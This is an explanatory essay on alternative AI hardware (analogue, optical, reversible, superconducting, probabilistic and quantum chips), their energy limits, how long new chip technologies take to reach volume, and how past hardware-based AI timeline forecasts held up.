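| Narayanan and colleagues | 4.2 | memory array, converters and control |
| Rubin at 4 bits | 15 | whole GPU, at its peak |
| Photonic reservoir computer | about 230 | processing unit only |
| Kalinin and colleagues | 500 | projection for a future machine |

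One of the two highest figures is an estimate for part of a device, and the other is a projection. This is a reason to doubt the claim in *What is next for LLMs?*, a review of photonic chips, that the most advanced optical systems already beat electronic ones by orders of magnitude in energy efficiency. The review also compares the optical systems with an NVIDIA GPU that performs 0.63 trillion operations per joule, less than half the H100's figure.

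### What free matrix products would save

Amdahl's law says that speeding up one part of a task helps only as much as that part's share allows. The same applies to energy. Suppose matrix products take 70% of a system's energy and new hardware makes them s times as efficient:

> total gain = 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/s)

The system becomes 2.7 times as efficient with s = 10 and 3.3 times as efficient with s = 100. Even if matrix products used no energy, the gain would be only 3.3 times. If the new hardware also needed converters that used 10% of the original energy, the maximum gain would fall to 2.5 times.

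The share of energy used for arithmetic depends on the chip and the task. According to the ten-year roadmap *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), moving data now takes more energy than computing. If so, eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would less than double the efficiency.

Computing in memory can do better because it also avoids moving the weights. If moving weights took another 15% of the energy in the example, eliminating both uses of energy would cut the total by a factor of 6.7. But GPUs already share each weight they read among many users, so there is less to save. Caches, networking and cooling would also continue to use energy.

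### Computing below the reliability floor

Digital switches need about 100 kT of energy because a single wrong bit can completely change a number or send a program to the wrong instruction. In a neural network, each output is a sum of many products, and independent errors in those products partly cancel. A small remaining error usually doesn't change the answer, because the model picks the option with the highest score, which is often well above the second highest. Mamaluy and colleagues therefore argue that hardware for running neural networks can operate below the minimum energy that digital logic needs.

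A capacitor shows how far below it could go in principle. Heat makes the voltage on a capacitance C fluctuate by √(kT/C). If this noise may be at most a fraction r of the signal voltage V, the signal needs an energy of

> C × V² = kT ÷ r²

The errors on IBM and Micron's chip were about 4.1% of the largest output. At that noise level, a column that adds up 512 products needs about 600 kT, or about 1.2 kT per product. A digital multiply-add takes thousands of switching events, each of which needs at least about 100 kT.

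Today's analogue chips are far from this limit. IBM and Micron's chip uses about 0.5 picojoules for a multiply-add, or about 100 million kT. So far, the tolerance for noise has mainly let designers use less precise converters and imperfect memory cells.

Neural networks tolerate random errors much better than errors that all point in the same direction. If a chip splits a matrix product into K parts, random errors grow only with the square root of K, while errors in the same direction grow with K. Meyer and colleagues give this as one reason their chip lost more accuracy on the larger network. Running that network's last layer digitally raised the accuracy by 6%.

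Errors can also build up from one layer to the next. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) notes that high precision in one matrix product doesn't guarantee similar precision after many. The optical processor it describes matched digital accuracy, though, when it sorted news articles with BERT-mini, a small language model.

The digital parts of the system lack this tolerance. A wrong memory address or corrupted instruction can ruin the whole calculation, so these circuits have to stay above the reliability floor.

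Training needs more precision than running a finished model, because it changes the weights in many tiny steps. A cell with 16 levels can't record a change of a thousandth of its range. According to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), training on analogue hardware remains an open problem for most kinds of models, and one option is to do the main training on conventional chips and use analogue ones afterwards. In that case, analogue hardware would make AI systems cheaper to use but would not reduce the cost of the main training.

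### Spiking and brain-like chips

The artificial neurons in a spiking chip communicate through short pulses. When a pulse arrives, the neuron adds the weight of that connection to a running total, and it sends out its own pulse when the total crosses a threshold. This replaces multiplications with additions, and connections that carry no pulse need no computation. If 5% of the neurons fire in a given step, the chip does a twentieth of the additions that a full matrix product would need.

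But one pulse carries much less information than an ordinary number. If a neuron represents a value from 0 to 15 by its number of pulses, the chip needs 15 steps. At 5% activity per step, it does 0.75 additions per connection, which removes most of the saving. Spiking chips are also worse at sharing weights between users, because different inputs activate different neurons.

Unlike Great Sky's superconducting optical network, many brain-like chips are ordinary digital CMOS. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that such chips can't beat the physical limits of CMOS, so any advantage must come from doing less work or moving less data, which depends on the task. They consider these chips suitable for low-energy, real-time tasks, but the throughput is too low to train large models.

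### Sampling from noise

Probabilistic chips, also called thermodynamic chips, use noise to make random choices. Their basic element flips between 0 and 1 by itself, and an input x makes one value more likely:

> probability of a 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

In a network of such elements, each x is a weighted sum of the states of the neighbouring elements. As the elements keep flipping, the weights set how often the network visits each pattern of states, so the chip draws samples from a probability distribution. A digital chip would need a random number generator and many switching events for each flip. Conventional computers still have to determine the weights, load them and process the samples.

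Today's language models would gain almost nothing from probabilistic chips. A model that uses a trillion weights per token does about two trillion operations for each random choice it makes. The chips could save a lot of energy only if developers switched to models that consist mainly of sampling. Even then, successive samples resemble each other, so the network's bits may have to flip many times before it produces an independent sample.

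Splitting Infinity's blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* casts doubt on analogue hardware in general, including this kind. It argues that temperature changes, manufacturing differences and interference distort continuous signals, and that most analogue computing companies have failed or switched to digital logic. Noise is useful in a probabilistic chip, but differences between its elements would still bias the samples.

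### Quantum computers

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, and one quantum operation can change all of them at once. But measuring the qubits gives only n ordinary bits. A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel so that the measurement probably gives a right one. Researchers know how to do this for some problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. Conventional computers still prepare the input, control the qubits and help correct errors.

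The known quantum speed-ups don't apply to ordinary neural-network training. Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes, enough in principle to represent a trillion weights. But loading a trillion unrelated numbers takes around a trillion operations, and each measurement returns only 40 bits, so reading out the trained weights would take at least billions of runs. Some quantum algorithms for linear algebra are exponentially faster than conventional ones, but only if the data are easy to load and the user needs just a summary of the result.

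Training also relies on backpropagation, a very efficient conventional method. Calculating how every weight should change takes about three times as much computation as running the network once. The standard method for quantum circuits needs at least two separate runs for each adjustable parameter, so a billion parameters would need at least two billion runs, each repeated many times to average out the randomness of measurement.

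Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in about √N steps, applies to more problems but gives a smaller speed-up. Searching a trillion possibilities takes about 785,000 steps. If each step took a millisecond on an error-corrected machine, the search would take 13 minutes, while a conventional computer checking a billion possibilities per second would take about eight minutes on average. Training a neural network also doesn't require a blind search, because backpropagation computes which way to adjust each weight.

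Some investors are betting that better algorithms will appear. Sygaldry (2026), a startup co-founded by the quantum computing entrepreneur Chad Rigetti, announced $139 million in funding for quantum servers that it says will "exponentially speed up" AI training and inference. The announcement doesn't name an algorithm or give any measurements.

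## How long a new kind of chip takes to reach data centres

Engineers have built working reversible, superconducting and analogue chips, but none can yet replace a GPU. Earlier changes in chip technology took between two and 34 years to reach volume production, depending largely on how much of the existing industry they could reuse. Conventional chips keep improving in the meantime, so a technology that looks far ahead today may have lost its lead by the time it arrives.

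### The stages of adoption

1. **Working device.** A single switch or memory cell does its job in a laboratory.
2. **Working circuit.** Many devices together calculate something, such as a sum.
3. **Design tools.** Software can lay out circuits that are too large to draw by hand.
4. **Manufacturable process.** A factory can make many nearly identical chips, most of which work.
5. **Matching memory.** The memory can deliver data as fast as the new logic needs them.
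6. **Compiler and software.** A compiler translates existing AI programs into instructions for the chip.
7. **Pilot customer.** Someone outside the company uses the chip for real work.
8. **Volume.** Factories ship enough chips to fill data centres.

The stages overlap, but failure at any one of them can keep a chip out of data centres. In late 2026 the three kinds of hardware stood roughly as follows:

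| Stage | Reversible CMOS | Superconducting logic | Analogue memory arrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | ordinary transistors | works | works |
| Circuit | adders and shift registers | chips with tens of thousands of junctions | a chip with 24 million weights |
| Design tools | early, much work still manual | modified commercial tools | standard tools for the digital parts |
| Process | standard 22 nm CMOS | in development | flash memory bonded to a logic chip |
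| Memory | can use ordinary memory | unsolved | built in for weights, separate for caches |
| Software | planned | at an early stage | research methods for adapting models |
| Pilot customer | test kits, no published results | none known | none known |
| Volume | no | no | no |

Reversible CMOS is furthest ahead in manufacturing, because an ordinary chip factory could make Vaire's Ice River chip. But Ice River recovered only part of the energy used by very simple circuits. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's early silicon as a proof of concept. Superconducting logic still lacks dense memory that works at very low temperatures, which was also a problem for IBM's Josephson project. Great Sky's superconducting optical network may get its first regular user in 2027.

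### Four earlier transitions

| Technology | Starting point | First volume use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | first images, 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
| FinFETs | first device, 1989 | 2012 | 23 |
| Gate-all-around transistors | first device, 1988 | 2022 | 34 |
| Google's TPU | decision to build it, 2013 | 2015 | about 2 |

**EUV lithography.** *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese company NTT, presented the first EUV images in 1986 to an audience that hardly believed him. His method had a resolution of 4,000 nm. By 1990, researchers at AT&T had printed 50 nm features, according to *EUV Lithography*. Establishing the basic physics therefore took about four years, and making the technology work in a factory took another 29.

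The Dutch company ASML, now the only supplier of EUV machines, shipped prototypes in 2006 and its first production machine in 2013. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, had once predicted volume production for 2006. The light source caused much of the delay. It vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin per second with a laser, and it had to reach 250 watts before a machine could process 125 wafers an hour (Hofman 2022, *Making EUV*). Chipmakers also had to improve their masks, light-sensitive coatings and design software before Samsung sold the first product made with EUV in 2019.

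Intel brought FinFETs to market in 2012, 23 years after researchers at Hitachi described an early version, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started*. Chenming Hu and his colleagues at Berkeley won a US defence research contract and published a more manufacturable version in 1999. Hu told people at Intel and elsewhere that it would take about ten years to reach production. Intel announced its FinFET chips in 2011, so he was "off by one", as he put it in IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011). He said the difficulties in production were making all the fins the same height and width and adapting circuit designs to the new transistor.

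**Gate-all-around transistors** were first demonstrated in 1988, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Demos 256Mb 3nm MBCFET Chip*. The industry knew their advantages for decades, but in the early 2000s the structure was hard to make with lithography, according to Berkeley Lab (2025). Researchers there avoided the problem in 2006 by growing vertical silicon wires chemically. Their transistors performed about as well as standard ones of the time, but manufacturers eventually found ways to make the structure with conventional methods.

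Samsung announced the first production in June 2022, after working with the design-software companies Synopsys and Cadence (Moon, *Samsung Captures Both Size and Process with 3nm GAA*). TSMC followed at the end of 2025. But first production doesn't guarantee a large supply. Liang reports in *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA* that too few of Intel's and Samsung's 2 nm chips worked, which left TSMC as the only supplier to outside customers.

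**Google's TPU.** Google had considered special chips since 2006, but the few programs that suited them could run almost for free on its data centres' spare capacity. In 2013 it projected that three minutes of voice search per user per day would require twice as many data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google then designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months. On Google's own neural networks, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of the time, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt.

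The engineers saved time by reusing almost everything around the new design. They chose a 28 nm process, which was no longer the most advanced, and put the TPU on a card that fitted existing servers. The server sent instructions to the chip, so the chip didn't have to fetch its own. Programs written in TensorFlow, Google's AI software, could run on either GPUs or TPUs. The team also left out circuits for sparsity to finish sooner. Google was building the chip for its own use, so it didn't have to find a pilot customer.

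The TPU project was quick, but it used a method that goes back to at least 1980, in which data flow through the chip's multipliers in a fixed rhythm. Counting from 1980, the method took 35 years to reach Google's data centres, about as long as EUV or gate-all-around transistors.

### The slowest stage

Most of the delay for EUV, FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors came between a working device and a process that could make it cheaply and reliably. Part of that delay was voluntary, because manufacturers had little reason to adopt a difficult new transistor while the old kind still worked. Hu had expected planar transistors to last until somewhere below 25 nm.

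FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors needed new manufacturing steps but could still use silicon wafers and much of the existing equipment. EUV needed an entirely new machine, with 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers. Reversible CMOS needs neither new manufacturing steps nor a new machine, so designing the circuits and developing the design tools will probably be the slow stages. Analogue arrays made from flash memory can also use existing factories, although bonding the memory to logic adds a step. Superconducting logic needs new metals, even if it uses standard wafers, and its users would have to install refrigeration plants.

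Once a chip is in production, filling a data centre with it is comparatively quick. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build.

These dates come only from technologies that succeeded. In 1997 an American industry group ranked EUV as the fourth most likely successor to existing lithography, according to VerWey. X-ray proximity, electron-projection and ion-projection lithography all lost to EUV, despite years of work at companies such as IBM, Canon and Nikon. A forecaster who applies EUV's 33 years to superconducting logic therefore assumes that this technology will succeed too.

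### A moving target

A new chip has to compete with the conventional chips on sale when it arrives. If conventional efficiency grows at a rate g each year, it catches up with a fixed advantage after

> years = ln(advantage) ÷ ln(1 + g)

With a 25-fold advantage and growth of 40% a year, the result is 3.22 ÷ 0.336 = 9.6 years. Epoch AI's 2026 page on energy use still gives about 40% a year, the upper end of the range for AI chips.

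| Conventional progress per year | Time to improve 25-fold | What is left of a 25-fold lead after ten years | Lead needed today to be 5 times better in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9.6 years | × 0.9 | × 145 |
| 30% | 12.3 years | × 1.8 | × 69 |
| 20% | 17.7 years | × 4.0 | × 31 |
| 10% | 33.8 years | × 9.6 | × 13 |

If conventional chips become 40% more efficient each year, a product that takes ten years to arrive and is 25 times as efficient as today's chips would be slightly less efficient than its competitors. This applies to Snowcap, whose claimed 25-fold gain is relative to the best chips of 2025. Performance per dollar improves even faster. At 49% a year, conventional chips would make up a 25-fold advantage in about eight years.

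Progress could also slow down partway. Suppose conventional chips improve by 40% a year for 6.8 years, which makes them ten times as efficient, the further gain Dally expects from better design. After that they improve by 6% a year, the rate Frank and Edwards read from the industry's roadmap for logic gates. A 25-fold lead would then shrink to about twofold after ten years but take almost 23 years to disappear.

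The formula assumes the new chip's efficiency stays fixed, which is too pessimistic for some designs. Reversible CMOS can use newer process nodes and shorter number formats as they appear, so improvements in conventional chips erode less of its advantage. Superconducting logic gains nothing from smaller transistors, but it would need fewer junctions with shorter number formats.

EUV also had to compete with older lithography, which engineers kept extending, to the 45 nm node and beyond. By the early 2000s this had made EUV less urgent. But the older method became more and more cumbersome. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older method and nine with EUV. A new technology can arrive late and still succeed if the old one gets harder to improve, which is what developers of exotic hardware are counting on.

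### Research money and chip sales

| Recipient | Technology | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Vaire | reversible CMOS | $10 million in total by May 2025 |
| Great Sky | superconducting and optical | $14 million |
| Snowcap | superconducting logic | $23 million |
| Neurophos | optical | $110 million |
| Quandela | quantum | €130 million |
| Sygaldry | quantum | $139 million |
| ASML | EUV research | over €6 billion in 17 years |
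| Sellers of AI chips | conventional | about $196 billion in 2025 |

The last figure is the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending on AI chips. At that rate, buyers spent as much in about two hours as Vaire, Great Sky and Snowcap had raised combined. Optical and quantum companies raise much more. Neurophos announced its funding round in January 2026, and Stanciuc (2026), in *French quantum startup Quandela raises €130M for fault-tolerant roadmap*, reported Quandela's in December.

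Chip sales and research budgets aren't directly comparable, though sales pay for the development of the next conventional chips. ASML's spending on EUV lithography is a better guide to the cost of a difficult new technology. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives an average of about €350 million a year, and others paid for much of the earlier research. Intel and its partners committed $250 million to US government laboratories in 1997. In 2012, when ASML was short of cash, Intel, Samsung and TSMC promised a combined $6 billion in exchange for shares and further EUV development. The machines also cost far more than expected. In 2001, ASML and Nikon quoted $15–20 million for an EUV machine, but ASML's first pre-production model cost $120 million.

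One per cent of the money spent on AI chips in 2025 would pay for several programmes of that size, so the industry could afford to develop exotic hardware. So far, it has shown little interest in reversible computing. Vaire's Rodolfo Rosini told Kahn that he approached many leading chip companies and found none actively working on it. One had considered it but put it "too far down the list". Government support has also been limited. In 2014 Erik DeBenedictis, then at Sandia National Laboratories, knew of no one with funding for reversible computing research. Sandia says a US nuclear weapons programme has supported its work on reversible computing since 2017, and calls the remaining engineering challenges "formidable".

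### Whether power shortages change the incentive

In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview by MIRI, a research group concerned with risks from AI, DeBenedictis predicted that the industry would keep using inefficient chips until the extra energy cost more than developing a replacement. At the time, he said, powering a computer over its lifetime cost about as much as buying it. AI chips now cost far more than their electricity, so the electricity bill is a weaker incentive to develop a replacement.

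A shortage of power is a stronger reason to adopt a new kind of chip, because a company that can't get a grid connection loses the income from chips it could otherwise run. Investors are funding low-power chips. *Velaura AI raises $110mn for low-power AI chips* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that says its chips cut AI power use two to four times and is talking to three of the four largest cloud providers. Efficient Computer (2026) has raised $173 million in total. Its first processor is in volume production, and it plans a data-centre version that would use less than a tenth of the energy of today's systems.

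But power shortages also make it more profitable to supply power. Voltus raised $225 million to sell spare capacity from homes and batteries to the grid and to large users such as Google (Dina, 2026, *'Electricity is now the constraint'*). VEIR raised $110 million for superconducting cables that would replace copper in AI data centres (Dina, 2026, *Superconducting power startup VEIR raises $110M for AI data centres*). These cables may well reach data centres before superconducting logic.

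Power shortages have therefore made efficiency more valuable, but exotic logic must compete for funding with solutions that could help much sooner. Even Velaura has limited time before conventional chips catch up. If their efficiency improves by 40% a year, they would match a twofold saving in two years and a fourfold saving in four.

### Developers' dates and sceptics' bets

*Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (Fanatical Futurist, 2025) reports that Vaire planned to have an AI inference chip on the market in 2027, and that the 4,000-fold efficiency gain was probably 10 or 15 years away. FirstPrinciples gives 2027 or 2028 for a commercially competitive chip. Both estimates for the chip look too early, because Google needed 15 months for the TPU even with well-understood circuits and mature design tools, and Vaire had not published results from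 a second test chip by late 2026.

Vaire's website also states a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years", which means 2041 if counted from 2026. If reversible logic takes as long to reach volume production after Ice River in 2025 as FinFETs took after Hu's 1999 paper, it will get there in 2038, or sooner if AI speeds up the engineering. Replacing all other chips by 2041 is much less plausible, because old technology stays in use for a long time. Ice River itself, for example, uses planar transistors, more than a decade after Intel's first FinFET products.

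DeBenedictis was more cautious in 2014. He did not expect wide use of reversible computing by 2030, but thought it might appear where power is very expensive, such as in spacecraft or medical implants. He argued that new circuits would need new design tools and that engineers would have to learn to think in terms of different basic gates.

In an online debate about the limits of computing, one sceptic offered to bet that reversible computing won't become a practical multi-billion-dollar industry before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He objected that the circuits take up far more area and need a very restrictive style of programming. Vaire's design is meant to run existing programs, but the area problem remains. If reversible chips reach volume production only in the late 2030s, the sceptic would win unless AGI took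 at least that long.

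## Earlier forecasts that rested on a hardware path

Since the 1970s, people have used hardware trends to estimate when AI would arrive. Several of them predicted the speed or price of computers quite well. They were usually wrong about which technology would make this possible, and some badly underestimated how much computation AI would use.

### Moravec and the price of a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing power would match the human brain and then extrapolated when people could afford it. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based the estimate on the retina:

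1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so it corresponds to 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec saw support for his estimate in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the human brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but had no independent evidence for that fraction.

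His forecasts changed a good deal over the years, according to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*:

| When he made the forecast | Instructions per second to match the brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | a million linked microcomputers, for a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
| late 1970s | 10¹² | a supercomputer | about 2000 |
| mid-1980s | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
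| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | a $1,000 computer | before 2030 |

The first two dates assumed an effort like the Apollo programme or the nuclear weapons laboratories, but AI research never received one. Supercomputers still passed 10¹² operations per second by 1997, but human-level AI did not follow.

Moravec's 1998 forecast has held up well on price. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 16 bits, by Epoch AI's average. This comparison favors Moravec, because he counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer, and AI chips reach that speed only on matrix arithmetic. He also chose a cautious date. Desktop machines of the late 1990s ran about 5 × 10⁸ instructions per second, so reaching 10¹⁴ instructions per second by 2030 required a doubling every 22 months, while he thought performance was then doubling every 12.

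Moravec was wrong about the technology. He called miniaturisation the "keynote" of progress and expected conventional chips to last another decade, then gradually give way to components that exploit the interference of electron waves, which might speed up progress further. Those components never took over, and the gains came from ordinary transistors arranged in parallel and working on shorter numbers.

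For robots that rival human intelligence, Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, gave a date of 2050, which is still open.

### Bostrom's two brain estimates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound. For an upper bound, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted every signal in the brain:

> 10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second

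He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹². If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

Both predictions came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, and Japan's Fugaku passed 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Bostrom's update in 2000 was less accurate. He wrote that progress seemed faster than expected, because IBM planned a machine with over 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 2005, but no computer reached that speed until 2008.

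Bostrom expected "present silicon technology" to reach its physical limit in about 2007, but he didn't rely on one successor. He listed several possible ways forward, including EUV lithography, stacked layers, gallium arsenide, quantum transistors and large numbers of processors working in parallel. Most of the later gains came from parallel processors, while gallium arsenide and quantum transistors did not replace silicon in computers.

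Bostrom's expectations for software were less accurate. He thought researchers might know enough by 2012 to copy the brain's learning methods, and he doubted that backpropagation would work well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use backpropagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. His paper made a case for superhuman AI by about 2033, though in 2008 he added that he thought the chance was below 50%.

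### Kurzweil's sixth paradigm

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his forecast on a longer history. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) described integrated circuits as the fifth technology in a series, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each took over when the one before it ran out of room to improve. In his data on 49 machines, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that a new technology would continue the growth in speed per dollar.

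Kurzweil expected this sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional molecular computing, ready well before Moore's law ended. Kurzweil (2007) mentioned a carbon nanotube circuit due on the market the following year.

Molecular computing has not replaced silicon. Chips did become three-dimensional, but by stacking ordinary silicon memory. Price-performance kept growing, though much more slowly than the annual doubling Kurzweil forecast. NVIDIA's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 from nine years earlier, whereas nine annual doublings would have made it 512 times as cost-effective.

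*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* disputes that there has been a slowdown, and extends Kurzweil's chart to 2023 with the trend "essentially unabated". But a 14-fold shortfall, which is large for someone forecasting the next ten years, is easy to miss on a chart that covers more than a century and many factors of ten.

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, which he has kept since 1999, according to the publisher's description of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*.

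### Clock speeds and energy limits

The industry roadmap forecast 10 GHz processors, about three times the speed they reached. It gave no date for AI, but anyone who used it to project how fast a single processor would run an AI program would have been too high by the same factor. Markov blames such errors on experts who counted on solutions long before anyone had developed and tested them. His second example is a 2004 roadmap that forecast 50 physical qubits by 2012.

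Frank's 2004 forecast of energy limits had a similar flaw, although it sounded pessimistic. He assumed that transistor energy would keep falling at the same rapid rate, which made the limits look close. Transistors took more than twice as long as he expected to reach the first one. He also expected conventional chips to reach the Landauer limit in 15 to 30 years, between 2019 and 2034. In 2022 the smallest gates were still about 1,700 times above it.

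In the same talk, Frank calculated how much power a computer with 10²¹ FLOP/s would need. With 2004 transistors, it would draw 10 gigawatts. Any technology that discards its signal energy would need at least about 40 megawatts, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ J per FLOP. NVIDIA's Rubin is already close to that limit, at 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ J per 4-bit operation, even though its gates use far more than their minimum energy. This is possible because Frank assumed double-precision arithmetic, with 100,000 logic operations per FLOP, and 4-bit arithmetic needs far fewer.

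### Cotra, Veedrac and the energy winter

In 2020 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, she expected smaller transistors, specialised chips and more efficient markets to cut the price of computation by about six orders of magnitude from its 2020 level, after which it would level off. She assumed price-performance would double every 2.5 years, so the price would take about 50 years to level off.

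Her assumed rate of 32% a year is below the 49% that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Conventional chips may also be unable to reach her price floor. Suppose hardware in 2020 delivered 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a fiftieth of what an H100 can deliver at peak speed over four years. A millionfold improvement would raise that to 10²³, ten times what a dollar of electricity buys at Ho and colleagues' 16-bit ceiling. Reaching that level would require shorter number formats, cheaper electricity or exotic hardware.

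*The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, an essay that appeared by December 2020, treated energy as the main obstacle to AI progress. Switching a transistor on a 5 nm chip took about 1,175 times the Landauer limit, so the essay concluded that a computation with a $1,000 energy bill could never cost much less than $1. Developers could use the remaining factor of 1,000 to train a GPT-4 and perhaps a GPT-5. After that, progress would depend on better algorithms or enormous budgets. The essay expected chips to reach the limit in about 20 years, or in 10 after accounting for energy losses in wires and elsewhere.

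Two of its assumptions were wrong or doubtful from the start:

- It took the efficiency of NVIDIA's V100 to be 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s for 300 watts, which leaves out the chip's matrix units. An H100 is 60 times as efficient as that figure, and Rubin at 4 bits about 640 times. Most of the supposed factor of 1,000 is therefore gone, yet the energy of a transistor has fallen only a little.
- By its own estimate, the electricity to train GPT-3 would have cost $350,000, compared with $5 million to rent the chips. Even free electricity would have cut the bill by only 7%.

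One reply was that algorithms were already improving quickly. OpenAI had found that training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less computation than it had seven years earlier. Another was that developers would use more power, since the sunlight falling on the United States carries 10,000 to 100,000 times as much power as the country's computers use.

In 2021 a writer known as Veedrac argued against the general pessimism about Moore's law. According to Epoch AI's summary, Veedrac claimed that transistor density could rise a further 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers could stack logic with little overhead for wiring and power. A 20-fold gain matches the industry's roadmap at the time, which implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, compared with 50 million on GPUs then on sale.

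NVIDIA's B200 of 2024 has roughly 125 million transistors per square millimeter. Since each of TSMC's next full nodes adds only 15–20% to density, a billion by 2028 looks out of reach, though chips may still get there later. Veedrac's broader conclusion, that physics would not soon stop AI from scaling up, has held so far.

### Epoch AI's GPU model

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to put a date on the end of progress. In the 2022 study from Epoch AI, they collected data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They started with 21 features that might explain a GPU's speed and ended up with two, the number of cores (units that calculate in parallel) and the size of the transistors, for which they used the name of the process node:

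> log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(node in nm)

In this formula, doubling the number of cores multiplies the speed by 1.9, and halving the node size multiplies it by 1.3. Core count alone explains 93.6% of the variation in speed (on a logarithmic scale), and adding node size raises that to 95%.

Next they extended both trends until each reached a limit:

- **Transistor size.** The absolute floor was 0.7 nm, the width of the fin in a laboratory transistor from 2020 and not much more than a silicon atom. Because heat or tunnelling might stop progress earlier, they drew the limit at random from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nm.
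- **Transistors per core.** Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can add cores only by making each one simpler. The simplest cores in the data had 600,000 transistors, and those of GPUs used for AI had at least 2.4 million. The median limit in the model was about 1.35 million.

They repeated the calculation 1,000 times. In the median case, the fastest GPUs reach the size limit in 2030 and the core limit in 2033. Speed then stays flat at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Across all runs, the plateau starts between 2027 and 2035.

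The predicted plateau is above the H100's ordinary 32-bit speed of about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the narrow forecast could still turn out right. But the H100 came out in the same year as the study, and its matrix units already performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, the top of the predicted range. Rubin performs 4 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits and 35 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu explicitly excluded matrix units and counted only 32-bit operations, so they left out the gains from matrix units and shorter formats, the two largest sources of progress in NVIDIA's own breakdown.

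Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) still uses 32-bit speeds, with a note that AI training usually runs faster at lower precision. Anyone who reads a hardware trend from such a chart will underestimate the progress of AI chips.

The model also applies a physical length, the 0.7 nm floor, to node names, which are only labels. Node names will probably reach the median limit on schedule, since TSMC's 1.4 nm node is due in 2028, but the spacing between that node's gates will still be tens of nanometres. Larger packages also undermine the core limit. The formula puts the middle of the plateau at about 80,000 cores with 110 billion transistors in total, but the B200 has 208 billion because it joins two dies.

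The study's price estimate contains a more serious mistake. The estimate is that GPUs at the limit would deliver 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar over three years. One GPU running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs that many FLOP in total over three years, so the figure is correct only if a GPU costs one dollar. At $10,000 per GPU, the result would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, which the H100 already reaches at 16 bits.

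### The brain's energy efficiency

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, argued in 2022 that AI has little room to improve very suddenly once it can design its own hardware. Some people expect such a jump because they think the brain is far less efficient than physics allows. Cannell thinks the brain is already close to the physical limits for a machine that discards the energy of its signals. Much of the brain's energy goes into carrying signals between neurons, and an ordinary wire uses more energy to carry a signal farther. A computer with as many connections over similar distances would need a similar amount of energy.

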